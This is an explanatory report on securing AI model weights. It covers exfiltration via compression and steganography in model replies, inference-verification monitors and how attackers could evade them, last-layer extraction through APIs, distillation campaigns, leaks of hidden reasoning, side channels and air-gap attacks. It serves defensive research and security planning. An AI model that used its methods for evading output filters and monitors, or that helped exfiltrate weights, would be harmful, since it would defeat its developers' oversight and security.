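Compression matters most when the server sends only text, because it makes a nearly hopeless theft likely to succeed. Images and speech carry so much data that the theft would probably succeed without compression. One remedy is to generate images and speech on separate machines and limit the traffic between them and the server that holds the language model's weights. Designing that system requires knowing how the parts of the product work together.

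The success rates depend heavily on the assumed 0.1%. In the formula, a theft through 200,000 fake accounts is no easier to notice on a given day than one through 20, which is unrealistic. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the formula leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own server, which might expose the attacker.

They tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

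- **Making the weights harder to compress.** They fine-tuned a model so that its weights had fewer regularities to exploit. Compression became only 3% to 10% more costly.
- **Changing the weights during the theft.** The server regularly rearranges the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can use standard algebra to undo much of this. The researchers got a single layer working again with little training, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.
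- **Marking each copy.** They hid a code for the time and place of the copy in one layer. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is cheap and works, although, like Mistral's, it can't prevent a leak.

### When a lot of data has to leave

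A tight cap suits a research server but not one that answers millions of customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. RAND's 5% limit would allow a one-terabyte model to send out about 137 megabytes a day. Even if OpenAI spread its traffic evenly over 100 data centres, each with its own copy of the model, each centre would need to send out more than 70 times that amount.

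A cap on uploads can still help. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post, Greenblatt predicted that the servers running a lab's most powerful model would send out at most a few thousand times the model's size over its lifetime. A thief would then need a noticeable share of that traffic to copy the weights, and a simple upload limit would stop the thief from copying them any faster.

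Developers can also tighten the limit by compressing customers' text before it leaves the chip, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* proposes. This depends on text being easier to compress than weights. That is true for lossless compression, but a thief who can repair a damaged model can compress the weights further by discarding some information, while the defender must preserve customers' text exactly.

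By the post's estimate, a cap alone would delay the theft of a whole model by only about a day. One commenter objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would therefore have to use the spare capacity a company keeps for busy periods, or hide the weights in replies that look normal.

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025. Its security systems can block unusual transfers, but the limits were not yet as low as the company wanted. Anthropic expected the limits would eventually make it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. Its accompanying report lists these controls alongside measures such as two-person approval, and says they are meant to stop non-state attackers.

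### Checking whether the model really wrote the answer

Ordinary filters are bad at finding weights hidden in normal-looking replies. A filter can block long strings of digits, but an attacker can turn the digits into words. The filter can also block text to which a language model assigns low probability, but an attacker can encode the weights in the choice between several natural words at each step. Hiding a message in harmless material is called *steganography*.

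*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that preventing model theft is in many ways the same as preventing any other data theft, but lists three differences. The weights are large and the server's work is predictable, which helps the defender, but users expect to make a huge number of requests every day, which helps the attacker.

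Their defence makes use of the predictability. The software that runs a model uses a random number to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Computers usually generate such numbers from a starting value called a *seed*. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should pick the same token again. An attacker who wants to hide data has to pick different ones, so rerunning the request can reveal the change:

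1. The system records each prompt, reply and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the exchanges at random and recalculates what the model should have written.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
4. The security team investigates if too many tokens look suspicious.

The recalculation doesn't always match, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, these differences left the next token uncertain about 2% of the time. An attacker can hide data in those cases without standing out, so the checker has to know how much variation is normal. The researchers measured this variation for several public models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights.

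For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, if the server sends out a terabyte a day, this would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. If the thief could compress the model to a fourteenth of its size, the theft would take about two weeks.

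That calculation assumes the thief receives all the server's traffic. In Brown and colleagues' text-only example, the thief controls only 200,000 of 100 million accounts. Reducing the hidden share in this example from 10% to 0.5% would extend the theft of the compressed model from 188 days to about ten years. The two papers measure this share differently, so the result is only a rough guide, but it shows that keeping out fake accounts, an ordinary job for any large website, can matter as much as the machine learning.

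False alarms could be a problem. The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. If errors are independent across tokens, a 500-token reply would almost always contain a false alarm at 1%, but only about one reply in 20 would at 0.01%. At either rate, the security team would have to look for patterns across many replies and decide whether to group them by customer, machine or something else.

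The check takes fairly little compute. A model generates a reply one token at a time, but the checker already has the whole reply and can process it in a single pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient. The checker also needs only a sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100, and is still small for a service with millions of users. The same check can reveal bugs that make a model give wrong answers, so a developer might want it anyway.

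This defense depends on the attacker being unable to control the checking server, alter the log, predict which replies the server will check, or choose the seeds. The attacker also can't have another way to send data, such as varying the delay between words. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checker on separate hardware, perhaps under a different team. They didn't test *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up replies by having a smaller model draft them, and an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens uncertain.

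Checking a sample of replies afterwards also won't stop someone who doesn't mind being caught. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each before anyone reacts. A developer also needs to cap total output or hold back replies until the checker approves them.

Parts of such a system exist outside the laboratory. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions physical devices that intercept and analyse traffic to and from a cluster of chips, with prototypes in 2025 and 2026. One use would be to log requests and replies so that another cluster can rerun them.

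This defence is AI-specific because using it requires understanding how a model selects its words and why two untampered runs can differ, even though smuggling a file out in harmless-looking messages is an old trick. The defence came out after RAND's 2024 study, so the earlier count of eight AI-specific measures doesn't include it.

### Protecting the weights in the chip's memory

Permitted interfaces offer little protection if an intruder can bypass them by taking over the machine they run on. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by using special hardware to make the weights readable only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't look into. RAND says the protected area must also create and keep the decryption key, resist physical tampering, and run only code that auditors have approved and signed. That code may output only the model's answer.

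RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that it is now available on some of these chips, but that most developers still run their models without it. The paper estimates the added delay at about 10% to 20%. Every machine involved also has to support the technology. Current chips control access to the weights in their main memory but don't encrypt them, so someone with the right equipment and physical access to the chip might still read them. The participants consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

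Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a stopgap that needs no new hardware and is meant only to make theft harder. AI software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes it easy to rebuild a model from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM scatters the blocks and slows down some transfers, with little effect on the speed of the model. This could hinder another customer of the same data centre, or a technician who taps the connection to a chip. It won't stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system and can find out where the pieces are.

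### The dispute over output limits

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits work and what they cost. The compression results make the sceptics' case stronger than it was in 2024, because a limit that looks safe for a terabyte may be much too loose for 70 GB. But a limit is still useful if the developer takes compression into account when setting it. At 400 KB an hour, copying out even 70 GB would take about 20 years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

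How much such a limit would slow research depends on how researchers work. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each. Exporting all of them takes two megabytes per token, so a single 500-token conversation would use up RAND's entire monthly quota of 1 GB. If the researcher can analyse the numbers where the weights are stored and export only a chart, the same study might need a few hundred kilobytes. To make this possible, somebody who knows both the research and the security requirements would have to rebuild the research tools.

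The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease this conflict, because letting someone use the weights through a narrow interface is less risky than giving them the file.

A developer can test a proposed export limit by logging how much data each research team exports over a few weeks, working out which jobs the limit would have blocked, and checking whether those jobs could run next to the weights instead. Anthropic found that introducing its own limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, and that this also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

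## Copying a model through its public interface

A developer that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers to strangers, however well it guards the weight files. Two attacks on RAND's list need only those answers. Model extraction recovers actual weights, and distillation uses the answers to train another model. Neither closely resembles stealing a customer database. Many researchers call both "model extraction", so a paper with that phrase in its title may be about either.

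### Working out the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract exact weights from commercial language models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Their method depends on the last step of the model's calculation.

Before choosing the next token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. The length of this list is called the *hidden dimension*. The last layer, a table of weights W, turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

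scores = W × hidden numbers

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. For example, the largest model in Meta's original LLaMA family turned 8,192 hidden numbers into 32,000 scores, so most of the scores depend on the others.

Suppose a tiny model has three words and two hidden numbers, x and y, and its last layer gives the words the scores x, y and x + y. A single answer, such as 2, 5 and 7, reveals little. After several answers, an outsider will notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two, so only two numbers lie behind the three scores. But the outsider can't tell whether the model stores x and y themselves or their sum and difference, because a different last layer could turn the sum and difference into the same scores.

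Carlini and colleagues did this with thousands of dimensions. They sent a model random prompts and collected the scores. Each answer added new information until they had as many answers as the model had hidden dimensions. After that, every answer was a combination of earlier ones. They found that point with singular value decomposition, a standard way to count the independent directions in a set of data. For five of the six public models they tested, the count was exact or off by one. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

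Commercial services didn't give customers the full list of scores, but some showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list by combining these two features over many requests.

With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the whole last layer of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they measured only the hidden dimension, which cost less than $200, and estimated that the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

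Any software team can easily restrict a feature, but it took machine-learning researchers to see that two seemingly harmless features could together reveal part of the model.

### Why the other layers are harder

The last layer of that LLaMA model has 262 million weights, or about 0.4% of its 65 billion. It is the easiest layer to work out because its output is the list of scores. The outputs of the other layers go through more complicated steps before they become scores.

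Researchers had previously copied entire neural networks almost exactly, but only small, simple ones. Some of their methods changed the input very slightly and measured how the output changed. Carlini and colleagues explain why these methods don't work on commercial language models. The input is a series of tokens, which can't be changed slightly. The models also contain parts that the methods can't handle, are orders of magnitude larger, and give outputs of limited precision.

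Whatever the method, the answers must also contain at least as much information as the weights the attacker wants to recover. A 500-token answer is about two kilobytes of text. Recovering a one-terabyte model with its weights rounded to fit in 250 gigabytes would take at least 125 million such answers, even if every character revealed something new about the weights. In practice, nearly all of the text would reveal nothing new, so the attacker would need far more.

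*JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' work, distinguishes attacks that copy a model's behavior from attacks that recover parts of the model. Its examples of the second kind include the 2024 result and a method for identifying a model's family. It describes such attacks as a particular danger for models on phones and other devices an attacker can get hold of.

The 2024 result helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so widely about extraction. It showed that some weights were cheap to obtain, which few people had expected, but it gave no way to obtain the rest. Carlini and colleagues thought later work might extend the attack.

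### Training another model on the answers

Distillation avoids the problem because the attacker doesn't need the original weights. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The attacker collects prompts that exercise the abilities they want to copy.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them.
3. The attacker throws out bad answers, for example by checking whether code runs.
4. The attacker fine-tunes their own model, the student, to give answers like the ones that remain.

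Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The disputes are about distilling someone else's model without permission.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Traces are especially useful for training because they show the student how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text.

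A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, or write many exercises for it to practise on. In both cases the student learns by trial and error, and the teacher's answers need not appear in the training data.

Distilling a model differs from stealing its weights in several ways. The distiller needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. The student model mainly learns the abilities that the prompts covered, so a campaign aimed at coding may miss much of the teacher's medical knowledge. When the developer releases a better model, the distiller has to start again. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, whereas an intruder could steal the weights of an unreleased one.

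The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, since a distiller has little reason to keep refusals in the training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research finding that distilled models often lose the original's safety training, and evidence that they can match, and sometimes surpass, their teachers at a fraction of the cost. A company that distils can also learn from several teachers and add research of its own, which weakens US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us".

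### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
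| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through resellers. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

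Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment details and other data attached to the requests. It says this led to specific researchers in DeepSeek's case. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

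The US government gave a much longer account on 8 September, in a joint warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens, through millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also say MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding agent that it was a MiniMax product.

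The agencies recommend that US developers:

- look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage;
- subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training;
- share information with one another, cloud companies and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign.

Some of the warning's details about DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. DeepSeek might have used those two to train later versions of V3, but not within the stated dates. The agencies also say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's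 *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offer this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed anything.

It is also uncertain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, but the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contain very little text compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. They could still matter a good deal, because a small set of well-chosen answers can have a large effect in the last stages of training.

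The Chinese foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese developers, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The charge of a double standard has some merit. Artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. But a double standard would not refute the allegation that the Chinese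 companies used thousands of fake accounts.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

Hiding the reasoning traces doesn't always keep them from customers. A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so some services send that reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the encrypted text, but the model has to use the reasoning it contains.

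*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports a weakness in this arrangement that exposed hidden reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Programmers often publish session logs without knowing what the encrypted blocks in them contain. The researchers decoded 315,320 of these blocks from public code repositories and found 182 passwords, keys or similar credentials. Leaked reasoning can therefore also help someone carry out an ordinary break-in.

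OpenAI found that an organised campaign was already collecting models' reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The people behind the campaign manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the protected reasoning. They didn't break the encryption or get into a database.

In October the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in *compaction*, the process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, writes for Xint that the flaw made large-scale distillation of leading models possible. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, writes that it let reasoning traces move from one OpenAI model to another, which could make building a rival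 cheaper. The researchers obtained the raw traces that OpenAI normally withholds, according to Mascellino (2026) in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes a mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei explains that the service now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that followed. Filters also check whether a model is about to put its reasoning into a command to another program. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

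At the lower rate, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 traces, compared with 540,000 before. A distiller with enough accounts might accept that, but the 998,000 failures would give OpenAI many chances to notice the campaign and close the accounts.

A good engineer could tie data to one session, a familiar method in web security, without knowing how the model reasons. But getting a model to stop repeating its own reasoning requires people who train models.

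Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for it and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. OpenAI can still read the full traces, but a company that uses OpenAI's agents on its own systems can't.

### Does distillation count as weight theft?

Distillation doesn't literally steal the weights, because they never leave the developer's servers and the student model ends up with different ones. RAND includes it because it can give an attacker much of what they would want from the weights. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the developer is worried about. A good copy may do as much harm as the original if the worry is that a rival will catch up, or that someone will run a dangerous model without safeguards. Distillation is a much smaller threat if the developer is worried about someone studying how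 it built the model or taking one it hasn't released.

The choice hardly affects RAND's list of attacks. Without distillation, four of 37 vectors are AI-specific, or 11% instead of 13%. It has a much larger effect on the record of real cases:

| What counts | Conventional cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The nine earlier break-ins, leaks and alleged attempts | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| The same, plus one campaign for each of the six Chinese companies | 7 of 15 | 47% |
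| Only cases in which weights got out | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| The same, plus the six campaigns | 1 of 9 | 11% |

The six campaigns are allegations, and counting one campaign per company is arbitrary. Still, if distillation counts as model theft, most known and alleged cases of copying are AI-specific. So anyone who says that weight theft is mostly a conventional security problem should say whether the claim covers distillation.

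### Which defences need machine-learning knowledge

Defending against an AI-specific attack can still involve a lot of conventional work. Distillers need accounts, and criminals were opening fake accounts at banks and online shops long before language models existed.

| Task | Who already does similar work | Knowledge of AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities and payments | Banks, online shops | None |
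| Finding accounts that belong together | Social networks, advertising companies | Little |
| Exchanging warning signs with other companies | Banks, security companies | Little |
| Telling distillation from heavy honest use | Nobody outside AI | A lot |
| Making answers less useful for training | Nobody outside AI | A lot |

SecureWorld describes most of the monitoring that the agencies recommend as a fairly conventional extension of existing practice. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for schools, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had often exploited. Conventional measures can also fail for commercial reasons. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Strict identity checks drive away some legitimate customers.

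Recognising what the accounts are doing is harder. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest customers would write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes the same point, that a developer may learn very little from a single request but a lot from a long series.

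Suppose 1% of ordinary customers' prompts fit a suspicious pattern, compared with 5% of a distiller's. An honest account with 700 prompts would have about seven matches and a distiller's account about 35, so they would be easy to tell apart. If the distiller spread the same work over 50 times as many accounts, each would send only 14 prompts, and most would have one match or none. The developer would have to work out which accounts belong together before it could see the higher match rate. The anti-fraud team can do that, but someone else has to decide which patterns to look for.

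Whoever decides which requests to block needs to know what makes good training data. A request to grade 10,000 answers against a list of criteria might come from a company training a rival model, but it might also come from an examination board or a researcher comparing several models. A security analyst without that knowledge could easily block the wrong one.

Changing the answers takes the most specialised knowledge. One method, *antidistillation sampling*, uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would make the student worse, and picks those tokens more often. In tests on school maths problems, this reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also the teacher's by 20%, and few customers would pay for a model that much worse at maths.

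Another approach is to rewrite the model's reasoning after it is produced. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the reasoning traces made them much less useful for training a student model. The teacher model's own performance stayed the same or improved. They could also hide a watermark in the traces and later detect it in the student with almost no false alarms.

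Such results may not hold against a determined distiller. Libon and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested these defences against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answer. A real attacker can ask again, throw out poor answers and clean up the rest. When they deleted repeated passages from the output of antidistillation sampling, the student recovered a significant part of its accuracy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a common test for ten defences. The test includes attackers who paraphrase the answers, or translate them into another language and back, before training.

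The agencies want developers to weaken the answers without telling the suspected distiller, who would otherwise switch to another account. Safety researchers and outside evaluators would be an exception and should be told about any change. As SecureWorld observes, this requires the developer to tell these groups apart reliably, and other heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting the full model. Customers wrongly given worse answers may never find out, so they may not complain as they could if they were blocked.

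## Defending weights against state intelligence services

The equipment for eavesdropping on a computer through an office wall is the same whether the computer holds model weights or diplomatic letters. Defending against it is therefore conventional security, but few security professionals have had to do it. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack vectors to be probably infeasible for the three weaker attacker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, the two strongest, and warned that many companies may not have considered these attacks.

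Even some senior experts don't know about certain state tools, partly because states keep them secret. In the late 1980s academics published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that weakened most of the ciphers then in use. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it then. Someone who had read every public paper on ciphers in 1980 would not have known to defend against it.

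States also collect zero-days in bulk. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people who find a software flaw to tell the government before the software's maker. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to learn of most flaws reported from China before anyone has fixed them.

### Signals that leak from hardware

A computer's electricity use, heat, sound and radio emissions vary with the work it is doing. In a side-channel attack, a spy measures one of these effects and uses it to infer the data. Western intelligence officers once recovered secrets from an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine by placing microphones in the office below. The US government knew about such leaks by the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on them appeared in 1985.

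The time a computation takes can leak data too. Suppose a program checks an eight-character password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right, so an attacker with a precise clock can find the characters one by one. With 60 possible characters, that takes at most 480 guesses, compared with up to 168 trillion for someone who has to guess the whole password at once.

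Side channels are usually slow, and many experts consider it infeasible to steal a whole model through one. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a terabyte would take about 250 years. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, and a thief who had the key could read an encrypted copy of the weights obtained some other way.

Side-channel attacks can be inexpensive. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment. Its experts disagreed widely about how feasible these attacks are. A state's main advantage may be that it can rent a neighboring office for a year and send people with experience in such attacks.

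At SL4, the machines that hold the weights must be out of sight of windows, away from thin shared walls, and in a separate room from any equipment the developer doesn't trust. An ordinary cloud service that doesn't give the developer its own room therefore fails this requirement. SL5 adds random noise and delays to outside connections. It also requires the model's computing time to be the same whatever values the weights have, so the developer needs someone who knows which steps of the model's calculation vary in duration.

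### Crossing an isolated network

An *air-gapped* network has no connection to the outside world. People still carry files in and out of it, and attackers have used this in several stages:

1. They infect an ordinary computer that belongs to someone with access to the isolated network.
2. The malicious code copies itself to a USB stick and waits for the person to plug it in on the other side.
3. It runs there, either because the person opens a file or because a flaw lets it start by itself.
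4. It copies data back to the stick, and sends it out when the stick next reaches a connected computer.

RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which found 17 families of malicious software built over 15 years to attack networks isolated from the internet. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Nearly half could start running as soon as someone inserted an infected USB stick. In 2008, one such program got into the US Department of Defense from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

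Isolated networks are also less isolated than their owners intend. One expert told RAND that automatic tests on secret and top-secret networks detected unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. An attacker can also create a connection by breaking something important, so that staff rush to repair it and plug in a diagnostic device. At SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even if a critical service is down.

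Code already running on a computer can sometimes send data out without a network, for example by playing ultrasound through the speakers or by using the disk cable as a radio antenna. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, lists such covert channels as one way to get weights out, along with a data centre's main network and the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines. It also says that the size of the weights makes covert theft harder.

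### Compromised suppliers and recruits

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, shows how much work a state may put into infecting one facility. According to reporting cited by RAND, the attackers hacked five suppliers and set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB stick.

A state can also own the supplier. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and weakened the cipher machines it sold to dozens of governments. Customers would not have detected this by checking that the machines came from the real manufacturer. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky for AI data centres, but says parts from elsewhere may also be compromised.

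Placing a recruit takes longer, because a state trains someone, helps them become a strong candidate, and waits for them to be hired. RAND points out that many organisations look for similar qualities, so an agency doesn't have to train a new person for each target. Marcus Klingberg, who passed research on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union, was deputy head of the Israeli institute that did the work.

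An agency can also approach existing staff under a false identity, pretending to represent a cause the employee already supports. For example, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might copy a file for a supposed campaign to slow it down. A counterintelligence officer would recognise the method, but might need help from AI researchers to guess which stories their colleagues would believe.

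### What SL4 and SL5 add

SL4 puts the most important controls in hardware, on the assumption that general-purpose machines and software can fail. The cap on outgoing data has to be physical, because an intruder could change a software setting. Every outside connection goes through a simple device that can pass on a few kinds of request but can't run other code. Logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't edit them.

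The developer also has to test its own defenses by attacking them. Software inside the protected system keeps trying to copy itself out and contact the internet, while a human team looks for less obvious ways out. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights have to wait at least 24 hours for approval, which makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers to push a change through overnight.

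SL4 requires four independent security layers, and SL5 requires eight. RAND considers a layer independent if the developer believes it would hold even after all the others had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer does. This is a much stricter requirement than having bought four or eight security products.

SL5 requires protection equivalent to what the US government demands for its most sensitive intelligence. Nobody works on the system alone, and inspectors regularly look for drill holes and swapped cables. If staff lose an encryption key, the data can't be recovered. Some of the government's rules for facilities that hold such intelligence are public, but RAND advises companies to ask the relevant agencies for the rest.

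| Measure | Level | Main expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting investors who could put pressure on the company | SL4 | Intelligence |
| Screening staff as strictly as people who handle nuclear weapons | SL4 | Intelligence |
| One-way links for logs | SL4 | Hardware engineering |
| A physical cap on outgoing data | SL4 | Hardware engineering, with machine learning to set the cap |
| Simple devices at every outside connection | SL4 | Hardware engineering, with machine learning to choose the permitted requests |
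| Rooms that meet top-secret standards | SL5 | Intelligence and building engineering |
| Mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed | SL5 | Hardware engineering |
| Computing time that doesn't depend on the weights | SL5 | Hardware engineering and machine learning |
| A secure module that holds and runs the model | SL5 | Hardware engineering and machine learning |

Some measures fall outside these three kinds of expertise. For example, both levels call for people who can find zero-day vulnerabilities, which takes exceptional skill in ordinary software security.

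By the earlier count, only ten of the 58 measures at these two levels need knowledge of models. The other 48 are conventional, but an experienced bank security team probably couldn't carry out many of them. RAND wants about 100 people on the security team at SL4, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of highly capable state attackers. AI companies are already recruiting from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

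Machine-learning expertise still matters at SL5 because compressed weights could fit within the limit on outgoing data. Up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, including data on disks and paper. For a one-terabyte model, SL4 allows that much through its network connections in a year. A thief who could compress the model to a fourteenth of its size, as Brown and colleagues did with a small one, would need less than two months to get it out. RAND also expects transfers to be rare and requires several people to approve each one, so the protection depends heavily on whether those people can recognise compressed weights labelled as test results.

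### Building hardware that did not exist in 2024

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. An isolated network could protect training and some research, but it couldn't serve customers. For serving customers, RAND proposed a machine-learning version of the tamper-resistant modules that protect secret keys. The module would hold the weights, run the model and perhaps fine-tune it, but have no way to output the weights.

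Unlike a module for keys, a module for weights would have to store terabytes, exchange data quickly with many other modules, and keep up with demand from millions of customers. Its designers would also have to decide how much freedom to give researchers who fine-tune the model.

Most of the public progress since then has been in plans, standards and designs. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, aims to give American developers the option of reaching SL5. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, set a three-year target, and according to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the group hopes leading developers will be protected against state attacks by 2028. More than 50 people are taking part, including staff from AI developers, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

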